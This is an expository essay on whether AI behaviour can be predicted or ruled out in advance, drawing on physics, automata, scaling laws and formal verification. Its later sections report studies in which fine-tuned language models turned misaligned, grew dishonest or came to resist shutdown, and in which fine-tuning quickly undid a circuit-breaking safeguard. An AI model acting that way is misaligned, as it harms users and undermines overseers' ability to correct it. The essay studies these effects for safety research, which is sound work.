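The energy changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*), which is zero because *ma* = −*kx*. Neither part of *E* can be negative, so ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and the weight can never be farther than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. Suppose someone pulls a 1-kilogram weight 10 centimeters out on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter and lets go. The energy is 0.5 joules, so the weight will never travel beyond 10 centimeters or move faster than 1 meter per second. We can calculate both limits without solving for its path.

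A formula already gives the path of a spring, so conservation of energy adds little to the prediction. It is much more useful for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position soon makes a detailed forecast wrong. But if the pendulum is released from rest, its center of mass can never rise above its starting height, and friction only lowers that limit.

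Some automata have conserved quantities. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, a car moves forward if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. No car appears or disappears, so a circular road that starts with 40 cars will always have 40, wherever the jams form.

These limits hold only while nothing outside interferes. A motor attached to the pendulum can lift it as high as the power supply allows, so the pendulum's own energy no longer bounds its motion. An AI agent that takes in new text and uses outside tools is more like the pendulum with a motor, and a bound on its behavior would have to cover those outside inputs.

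Critics doubt that learned systems have any comparably neat invariants. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) adds that the world these systems act in is hard to model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. Dickson therefore expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. This is a serious obstacle to any proof that has to model the world in detail. It matters less for a bound like the pendulum's, which requires only the starting height and the absence of a motor, though someone has to find such a bound first.

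Some quantities in a neural network stay exactly constant during training. Simon Du, Wei Hu and Jason Lee proved this in 2018 for one such quantity in networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. If training follows the steepest descent in very small steps, then for each hidden unit the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. A unit that starts with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 1 keeps a difference of 3 throughout training, whatever the data. But we cannot use this difference to predict whether the network will help someone build a weapon.

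### Pockets of reducibility in the wrong place

Wolfram expects every irreducible system to contain pockets of reducibility, and he regards proofs as a way of using them, since a proof summarizes infinitely many cases in finite form. The border of the doubling automaton is one such pocket. But he warns that a person can establish many facts about a program, such as what it never does or what it keeps constant, without establishing the property they care about. No finite list of facts covers everything an irreducible system does, so the list may leave that property out.

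Rule 110 has pockets of reducibility, but they don't help with most questions. The number of blocks that can't appear after the first few steps grows quickly with block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld calculated that without these blocks, a table for predicting blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3 percent of its entries. The smaller table still doesn't show whether a particular traveling pattern will ever appear.

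Wolfram thinks physics succeeds partly because scientists concentrate on the regularities they can summarize and leave the rest alone. Israeli and Goldenfeld similarly conclude that a system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that people can only choose among those. A physicist who finds that pressure obeys a simple law can decide to study pressure, but a regulator starts with a hazard and needs to know about it even if it obeys no simple law.

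Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an artificial automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, which is universal, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. Anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. That is enough if the danger lies in the digits, but it doesn't help if the danger lies in the letters.

### Averages and rare events

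The pressure in a liter of air is steady because it averages over more than 10²² molecules, and for the same reason it gives no information about any single molecule. The average prediction error of language models also behaves regularly, falling smoothly as developers increase the models' size and training data. But if a model gives a million answers and one of them is dangerous, that answer contributes one millionth of any average score, so two models with practically the same score can differ in whether they ever give it.

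Prime numbers provide an exact example of how little can be predicted from an average. Apart from 3, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and in the long run the two kinds are equally common. As one counts upward, the primes with remainder 2 first fall behind those with remainder 1 at the 23,338,590,792nd prime, according to Wolfram. Someone who had checked every earlier prime could easily conclude that this would never happen, and knowing the long-run average would not help them predict it.

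Predictions of coarse features can fail in the same way if they rest only on observation. Wolfram ran a two-dimensional automaton whose pattern stayed roughly circular for about 3,000 steps and then suddenly grew a "beak". Observing those steps would have been a bad basis for guaranteeing that the pattern would stay roughly circular. He says that such surprises are very common in his experience, and that finding one may take anywhere from thousands to trillions of cases. But his experience is with small abstract programs that he explores for their surprises, so we can't infer from it how often trained networks behave this way.

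Sornette is more optimistic about predicting rare events. He argues that many market crashes are "dragon-kings", his term for extreme events produced by an identifiable process in which growth feeds on itself. Before such a crash, prices tend to rise faster and faster, and different assets increasingly move together. He doesn't claim that these signs give the exact moment of the crash. He reports that his group warned of trouble before the US housing market peaked in 2006 and before large falls in Chinese stocks, but not how many of its warnings were false alarms, which one would need to know to judge the method.

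He also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 after rubber seals failed. Engineers had data showing that damage to the seals increased sharply at lower temperatures, but the launch went ahead at 2 °C. They could see the danger from the air temperature, a coarse variable, without calculating how each seal would behave.

Warnings of this kind require a danger that builds up or varies with something measurable. There might be such a warning if an AI agent gradually acquires access to more computers. A model might answer one unusual prompt with dangerous instructions without any such warning, since nothing needs to build up beforehand.

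### Which hazards a coarse description can capture

A coarse description captures a hazard only if no dangerous state shares its description with a safe one. In the Rule 146 example, the coarse row records every block of three 1s, so it captures the hazard if such blocks are what is dangerous. If a single 1 is dangerous, the coarse row does not capture the hazard, because it shows a 0 for both 000, which is safe, and 010, which is dangerous.

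Someone who only needs a guarantee can relax this condition by treating a coarse value as dangerous whenever any state it covers is dangerous. This is safe but may be very restrictive. In the rule 146 example, it would mean treating every coarse cell as dangerous.

It must also be possible to predict the coarse variables, or at least bound them, without knowing the details the description leaves out. The number of cars on a circular road meets this condition because rearranging the cars doesn't change it. The prediction can be inexact, but its error must be smaller than the safety margin. An estimate of a boiler's pressure that may be off by 5 percent is good enough if the boiler can withstand twice the estimated pressure. The bound must hold in every case that could arise, including those a hostile user would choose, so a law that holds only on average is not enough.

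An AI agent's total spending can meet all these conditions. If the agent can pay only through an account that refuses any payment that would take the total above a fixed limit, its spending stays within that limit whatever it buys and however it decides. It is much harder to find a coarse feature that identifies dangerous instructions for making a weapon. Two answers can have the same subject, length and tone, and differ only in whether one crucial step is correct. A developer who classifies answers by subject must therefore either allow the dangerous answer or block the harmless one too.

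## Can the result of training be predicted from the architecture and the data?

A training run is a finite computation. Anyone with the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the random seed (which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data) could repeat the arithmetic and get the final weights. So the claim that nobody can predict the result has to mean that nobody can predict it with much less work than training takes.

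Having to do all the computation of training to predict its result would still be a serious limit. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of data needs about 8 × 10²² operations. A developer who did that much arithmetic to predict the model would in effect have trained it.

The architecture and the data don't determine the result by themselves, because runs with different seeds end with different weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate this from other sources of error. Let *f* be some measurement of the trained network, such as its error on one test question, and let *g* be a prediction of *f*. If E stands for the average over seeds, then:

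E[(*g* − *f*)²] = (*g* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²]

The first term on the right is the distance between the prediction and the average result, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between seeds, which no method can reduce without using the seed. If *f* is 2 for half the seeds and 4 for the other half, the best single prediction is 3, with an average squared error of 1. Likewise, if a dangerous behavior appears with one seed in ten, someone who knows only the architecture and the data can at best forecast a 10 percent chance. Developers can remove this uncertainty by fixing the seed in advance, although rounding differences between chips may still change the result.

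### What gradient descent can compute

One reason to doubt that there is a general shortcut for predicting the result of training is that training can carry out very complicated computations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that it can when done by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using one example or a small batch at a time. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size trained by SGD can learn the same class almost as accurately. The proof relies on an initial network built to work like a computer, so that ordinary SGD updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm and keep its memory in the weights.

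A method that quickly predicted the result of every SGD run would therefore also predict the result of every efficient learning algorithm. This suggests that training has no general shortcut. It doesn't establish how much work a better prediction method could save, because SGD may take polynomially more steps than the algorithm it imitates. The proof also uses specially constructed starting weights, much as the proofs about rule 110 use carefully arranged rows. Developers usually start from random weights, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those runs have a shortcut.

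The same paper contains a prediction about training that requires no training at all. Suppose each input is a string of *n* bits, and the correct label depends on whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even. Such a function is a parity function. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has found nearly all the right positions does no better than one that is guessing. Abbe and Sandon capture this with a quantity they call cross-predictability:

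CP = E[(E[*F*(*x*)*G*(*x*)])²]

Here *F* and *G* are functions picked at random from the class, with outputs of 1 or −1. The inner average is over inputs *x*, and the outer average is over *F* and *G*. For parity functions, the inner average is 1 if *F* and *G* are the same and 0 if they differ. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on *n* bits, so CP is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits.

Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent with slightly noisy steps can't reach an accuracy above

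½ + (*J*/*σ*)(1/*m* + CP)^¼

where *m* is the number of examples that each step averages over, *σ* is the size of the noise, and *J* is the total movement that training would cause if the labels were random. When *m* is very large and CP is tiny, the network does hardly better than guessing. This holds for any architecture and any starting weights, as long as the network's size, the number of steps and the other settings grow only polynomially. With one example per step, 1/*m* equals 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out, which is why it doesn't conflict with the result about SGD. So knowing the task and the training method is sometimes enough to foresee that a network will fail to learn. Foreseeing what a successful network will have learned is harder.

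Abbe and Sandon also cite proofs that finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard. Like the hardness of checking a finished network, this is a worst-case result, and it has little bearing on which weights training will find. Gradient descent takes a fixed number of steps downhill and stops, whether or not it has reached the best weights, so anyone can compute its result in polynomial time by running it. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most researchers believe, gradient descent must miss the best weights on some datasets, but the proofs don't show which weights it finds instead.

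### A formula for infinitely wide networks

For one idealized kind of network, a formula replaces the training run. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training becomes much simpler as a network's layers grow infinitely wide. Suppose the network outputs zero for every input before training, and gradient descent then reduces the squared error in very small steps until it can reduce it no further. The trained network's output for a new input *x* is:

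*f*(*x*) = *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *y*

*X* is the list of training inputs and *y* is the list of their correct outputs. The function *K*, called the kernel, measures how much a training step that raises the output for one input also raises the output for another. *K*(*X*, *X*) is the matrix of these values for every pair of training inputs, and the exponent −1 means its inverse. *K*(*x*, *X*) is the row of values for the new input *x* paired with each training input.

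For example, suppose two training inputs have correct outputs 1 and 0. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. A new input has a kernel value of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Multiplying the inverse table by *y* gives 4/3 and −2/3, so the trained network's output will be 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3, or about 0.67. The new input is more like the first example, and the network's output is closer to 1 than to 0.

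In the infinite limit, *K* depends on the architecture and on how the developer draws the starting weights, but not on the random seed. The formula therefore predicts the network's answer to every input from the architecture and the data, without any training. This can take a lot of computation, since a million training examples would require a table with a trillion entries.

Real networks depart from the formula because they learn features. In an infinitely wide network, many tiny weight changes add up to the required change in the output, so each weight barely moves and *K* keeps its initial value. In a network of ordinary width, the weights can move enough to change which inputs the network treats as similar. A new image classifier might treat two photographs as similar only if their pixels match, whereas a trained one does so for photographs of cats in different poses. *K* therefore changes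 throughout training in a way that depends on the data, and evaluating the formula would require following those changes step by step.

Training a network of ordinary size also has a closed-form solution if only the last layer learns and the loss is squared error. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) points out in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* that this case is linear regression. The solution no longer applies when the earlier layers also learn, and much of a language model's ability comes from what those layers learn.

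### Derivation and extrapolation

The infinite-width formula is derived from first principles, so someone could use it without ever having seen a trained network. Most predictions developers make are extrapolations instead. They train smaller models or look at earlier ones, find a pattern and assume it will continue. A farmer likewise expects wheat from wheat seed without deriving the plant from its genes.

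If training were proved irreducible, that would rule out deriving its result with much less work than the training run itself. It would not rule out extrapolation, which doesn't try to reproduce the computation and may turn out wrong. The seven-step argument depends on a stronger claim in its fifth step, that nobody can learn what a network will do except by training and running it. Reliable extrapolation would refute that claim even if training were irreducible. A failed extrapolation wouldn't show that training is irreducible, since the extrapolated pattern may have been the wrong one.

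### The edge between success and failure

Sohl-Dickstein's experiment shows that the outcome of one training run may not predict the outcome of another with nearly the same settings. He trained a two-layer network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights on 272 random examples, usually for 500 steps. He kept the data and starting weights the same and varied only each layer's learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, over a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 values. He colored each point on the grid by whether the error settled down or grew without limit, then zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

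The boundary was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. He found the same in five variations of the experiment, including one with a single training example and one with small random batches. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the fractal dimensions he reported ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. The paper also extends the work to decoder-only transformers, the kind most language models use, and describes their boundaries as fractal-like.

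Near a fractal boundary between successful and failed training, a tiny change in the learning rate can decide whether training works, so a run's outcome can't be reliably predicted from runs with similar settings. This sensitivity doesn't rule out deriving the outcome, because the developer sets the learning rate and knows it exactly. A fractal can also be computationally reducible. Rule 90 produces a fractal triangle from a single 1, yet its later states can be computed without simulating every step. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) found that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function produces a fractal boundary once the ripple is rough enough to make the function non-convex.

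The experiment also tests only whether training succeeds, not how a successful network behaves. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to examine and notes that some parts of the boundary will not be fractal. He argues that the result should still be taken seriously because the best settings are typically close to the edge of instability.

Larger networks seem to be less sensitive to the choice of settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable error. The share rose from 7.9 percent for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent for models with 134 million. Those are still small models, but the trend doesn't fit the idea that training becomes more erratic as models grow.

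### Scaling laws for the average error

The best-known extrapolations in machine learning concern a language model's average prediction error, called the loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described its smooth fall with a mathematical law in 2020. The most common form of the law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, is:

*L*(*p*, *d*) = *ε* + *a*/*p*ᵅ + *b*/*d*ᵝ

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training small models and fitting the curve to the results. The constant *ε* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If *α* is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters roughly halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

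Nobody derived these five numbers from the architecture and the data, and they are easy to get wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed them trained early large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how the studies counted parameters and tuned the smaller models.

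Lourie and colleagues show how much the tuning matters. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Even then, they recommend caution about extrapolating the loss, because small errors compound. Their largest test model was about eight times the size of the largest one they fitted, which is a small jump compared with that from a laboratory experiment to a commercial model.

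### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

People usually want to predict whether a model will be able to do a particular task, rather than what its loss will be, and these predictions have been less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them, or 39 percent, performance followed a simple curve as the loss improved. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

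Small differences between experiments could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved smoothly while another's improved and then declined, though the groups had used some of the same training data. The groups had formatted the task differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

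Some of this irregularity may come from the measurements. One task seemed to have no trend in one group's data only because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that better methods may overcome the difficulties, as they did for training, which was once notoriously unreliable. But a developer trying to forecast a particular dangerous ability can't assume that it belongs to the predictable 39 percent, especially if smaller models show no sign of it.

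The 2026 study of small models relies on a different regularity, which Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025: models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If this holds generally, architecture matters less than one might expect, and a developer could learn about a planned model from any existing model trained on the same data to the same loss. This wouldn't work for a model meant to surpass all earlier ones, because no existing model would match it in both data and loss.

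### Predicting the effect of removing data

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom developed, predicts what a network would have been like with slightly different training data. They attach a number *u*ᵢ to each training example, which multiplies the example's effect on training. A value of 1 leaves the example in, and 0 removes it. They then calculate how a measurement *f* of the final network responds to a tiny change in each *u*ᵢ, following the change through every step of the run. If *S* is the set of examples to remove, the prediction is:

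*f* after removal ≈ *f* before removal − Σ ∂*f*/∂*u*ᵢ, summed over the examples in *S*

If three examples have derivatives of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, the method predicts that removing all three will lower *f* by 0.04.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random 1 percent samples of the data, retraining, and comparing the actual loss on test examples with the predicted loss. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, versus 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the derivatives for one measurement take about as much computation as the training run itself. A single set of these derivatives gives a prediction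 for every possible subset of the data.

These predictions are nearly exact and concern training runs that nobody has carried out, so they count directly against the fifth step of the argument. The method applies only narrowly, though. It needs one completed run to start from, so it can't predict the first. It also keeps the seed and data order fixed and requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although researchers can often modify them to be. Removing every example on one subject might also move the network much further from the original run than removing a random 1 percent of the data, and a straight-line approximation is less trustworthy over that distance.

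### Emergent misalignment

The most troubling surprises have come from fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

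Other groups have since produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time when asked about other subjects. Data that doesn't look malicious can also produce the effect. In *Position* (2026), fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9 percent of coherent answers misaligned, similar to the 4 percent another group had found with misaligned code. But these percentages are hard to compare. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they depend on which model judges the answers and the cutoff it uses, and two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

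The fine-tuning data alone may also be insufficient to predict the result. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training a model on certain documents can link two behaviors with no visible effect until later fine-tuning on one behavior brings out the other. A developer who examined only the later dataset would miss the cause.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether experts can predict the side effects of training data. They asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 fine-tuning datasets and choose, from a list of eight behaviors, one that each dataset would bring out. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 percent of their 168 predictions. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets brought out several of the behaviors. A leading language model scored 86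 percent on the same datasets.

The gap between the model and the researchers is less impressive than it looks, because when the model didn't pick the behavior a dataset was meant to produce, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down, which was true of 67 percent of the datasets. If only the intended behavior counts, the model scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing. The datasets also came from an automated search for side effects that readers would not expect, so people would presumably do better on ordinary ones. Still, unexpected side effects also occur with data that isn't artificial. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

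Poor human guesses show that reading the data is a weak way to predict its effects, not that the effects are unpredictable. Fine-tuning a small model first works better. The search had used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82 percent of the datasets it found also increased the same behavior in a model with 14 billion. But this method is less reliable for effects that readers miss, where a warning would be most useful. Only 53 percent of the datasets whose effects automated readers had failed to guess had the same effect on all five other models tested, compared with 84 percent of those they had guessed correctly. Some effects did not reappear even when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same dataset again.

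### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

Several groups now try to forecast the side effects of training by examining the model and the data beforehand. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. They run a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, average its activations (the numbers its units produce) in each case, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with the trait. If a set of training examples pushes the activations in that direction, they expect fine-tuning on those examples to strengthen the trait.

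Li and colleagues use a simpler measurement. They average the model's activations over all the prompts in the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning it, and measure how far a new prompt's activations are from that average. The closer a prompt is, the more harmful they expect the answer to be after fine-tuning. They tested this on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, with 12 combinations of models and datasets. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more harmful answers. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

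That correlation overstates how well the method would work in practice. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they report the result from the best-performing layer. The method also ranks prompts by risk without giving the overall rate of harmful answers. But it shows that the effect is strongest near the training data and weakens with distance.

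They also question the idea of a single evil persona. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. When they took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. A forecast that relies on one direction for all datasets could therefore be badly wrong.

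Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They average the model's activations over the training data, multiply the average by a number, and add it to the activations while the model answers test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. They tried it on data that looked harmless but shifted a model's stated preferences. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each item as its favorite:

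| Item | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multipliers and chose the one with the best result, which a developer may be unable to do before knowing the outcome.

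Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. This gave more than 5,000 cases in which a forecaster could estimate the chance that fine-tuning would make a model noticeably worse in a given way. They set aside the five most capable models and some of the datasets for testing, so the forecaster had to learn from weaker models and different data.

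Language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Chen and colleagues score forecasters by how often they assign a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the researchers' own system scored 0.80. In that system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how common the problem was in earlier runs and how often the target model already shows it.

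A score of 0.80 is well above chance but far from perfect. When Chen and colleagues balanced the test so that half the cases were real problems, the system classified about 70 percent correctly. Its probability estimates had an average squared error of 0.134. Always predicting 22 percent, roughly the share of test cases with problems, would have given an error of about 0.17. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation. When the researchers used the system to clean a dataset, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

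The system extrapolates from the results of earlier training runs, which it used to learn its formula. It can therefore predict only kinds of misbehavior that someone has already defined and measured, whereas Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment without looking for it. Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster that predicts whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and they suggest testing it on failures left out of its training.

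## Can a class of hazards be ruled out without exact prediction?

A forecast of what fine-tuning will do to a model can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Ruling out a hazard takes a statement that is never wrong, though it can be much vaguer than a forecast. Let *B* be the set of everything a system might do, and *H* the set of hazardous behaviors. Nobody has to know exactly what is in *B*. It is enough to find a set *O* that contains all of *B* and has nothing in common with *H*:

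*B* ⊆ *O* and *O* ∩ *H* = ∅

The set *O* is an over-approximation. It is sound if it includes everything the system might do. It may also include many things the system will never do, which don't affect the check unless any of them are hazardous. If *O* overlaps *H*, the check is inconclusive, because the system may never do anything in the overlap.

The main reply to the argument from Rice's theorem and irreducibility is that neither prevents anyone from finding a set that contains every behavior the system can produce, along with some it can't. The practical difficulty is finding such a set that is small enough to exclude the hazard, which would rule the hazard out without exact prediction.

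### Too large without being wrong

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot turned this idea into a general method for analyzing programs, called abstract interpretation. An abstract interpreter runs a program on a description that covers many inputs at once, such as a range of numbers, rather than on a single input.

Suppose a program receives a number *x* between 0 and 10 and computes *x*² − *x*. An analyzer calculates that *x*² lies between 0 and 100, then subtracts a number between 0 and 10 to get a range from −10 to 100. This range is wider than the true one, −0.25 to 90, but it contains every possible result. The analyzer can therefore rule out a hazard defined as a result above 150, but it raises a false alarm if the threshold is 95. Rewriting the formula as *x*(*x* − 1) removes that alarm, because multiplying a number between 0 and 10 by one between −1 and 9 gives a range from −10 to 90.

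Undecidability usually causes trouble in loops. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 while the counter is below 100. The analyzer computes the counter's range as 0–0, then 0–1, then 0–2. It then jumps to "0 or more" instead of following every round, and uses the loop's condition to cut the range back to 0–100. An analyzer that takes such jumps always finishes, even on a program that runs forever, because it doesn't determine whether the program halts.

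The Cousots and their colleagues later built Astrée, an analyzer for aircraft software. In 2003 it proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large to store. The analysis took less than an hour and a half and raised no false alarms. The researchers had added descriptions suited to flight control, including one for the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. The program was also easier to analyze than most because it used no recursion and reserved all its memory in advance.

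Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors without predicting what the program would do on any flight. It did not prove that the aircraft would fly safely, which is a much larger claim.

### Limiting what any weights can do

Bounds that hold for every set of weights training could produce are the most convenient for trained networks, because a developer can establish them before training. One such bound limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input.

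If we treat a list of numbers as a point in space, any two inputs have a distance between them. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can multiply the distance between two points. The layer then applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. An activation function is 1-Lipschitz if it never increases a distance. The one above meets this condition. For example, 3 and −1 are 4 apart, but they become 3 and 0, which are 3 apart.

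If every layer has a norm of at most 1 and every activation function is 1-Lipschitz, no step in the network increases a distance. So for any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the network *f* satisfies:

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *x*′‖

If the input changes by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1, regardless of the training data or random seed. This bound assumes that the developer keeps each layer's norm at or below 1, for instance by measuring it after every training step and scaling the layer's weights down if it exceeds 1.

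Suppose an image classifier built this way scores "cat" 1 higher than the next-highest label. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the size of the change in the input, so we know, without searching for the most damaging change, that no change smaller than 1/√2 (about 0.71) can alter the label.

Without the limit, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. If ten layers each have a norm of 2, it allows a change of 0.1 to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although the real growth may be far smaller. The limit also prevents the network from learning functions that change steeply. Ordinary transformers need redesigning to satisfy it. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the standard attention component, which lets each token draw on others, can magnify changes without limit when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

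A bound on sensitivity also has little to do with most of the hazards people worry about in language models. If a model answers one prompt with dangerous instructions, the bound guarantees nearly the same output for any prompt close enough to it. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, yet it may not be a small change in the numbers that represent the request.

### Limiting how much the system can compute

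The number of layers limits a network in another way that doesn't depend on its weights. Suppose there are five cups in a row, and someone swaps two of them, then another two, and so on, and at the end asks where each cup is. Following the swaps one at a time is easy, but a transformer must process a long list of them in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that very shallow parallel circuits can perform any computation that a transformer of fixed depth and realistic precision performs in a single pass. Most researchers believe that such circuits cannot track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can do so in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its training data. The limit disappears if the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, because each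 new line depends only on the previous line and one more swap.

A developer can know this before training, but the bound depends on an unproved conjecture and doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. A deep model may handle lists longer than any that matter in practice.

The bound is also useful only against hazards that require long step-by-step calculation. A model needs very little calculation to repeat a dangerous recipe it has memorized. For hazards that do need a long calculation, a developer could cap the number of intermediate tokens, but a model that can run code could pass the work to another program, so the cap must apply to the whole system. The result may be more useful for monitoring. If a single pass can't carry out a long plan, the intermediate steps have to appear in text that the model writes, where someone can look for them, though the text may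 not be easy to understand.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the data

Suppose someone chooses a random 128-bit password and never puts it in a model's training data or prompts. The model's chance of guessing it in one try is 2⁻¹²⁸, whatever its architecture. This can be proved before training, because nothing the model learns depends on the password.

Scientific facts are connected, so a model that has read ordinary biology textbooks might work out some of what a filter removed from its training data. The filter will also miss some documents. Researchers therefore have to test how well filtering works. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, removing documents about biological threats from the training data of some of them.

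A language model first compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 papers. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a classifier, which checked whether it was about the unwanted subject. This two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8.4 percent of the main training set. This removes many harmless documents in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

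O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

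On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge did not decline. They also showed substantial resistance to relearning the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on such articles had no effect on what they knew about biological threats.

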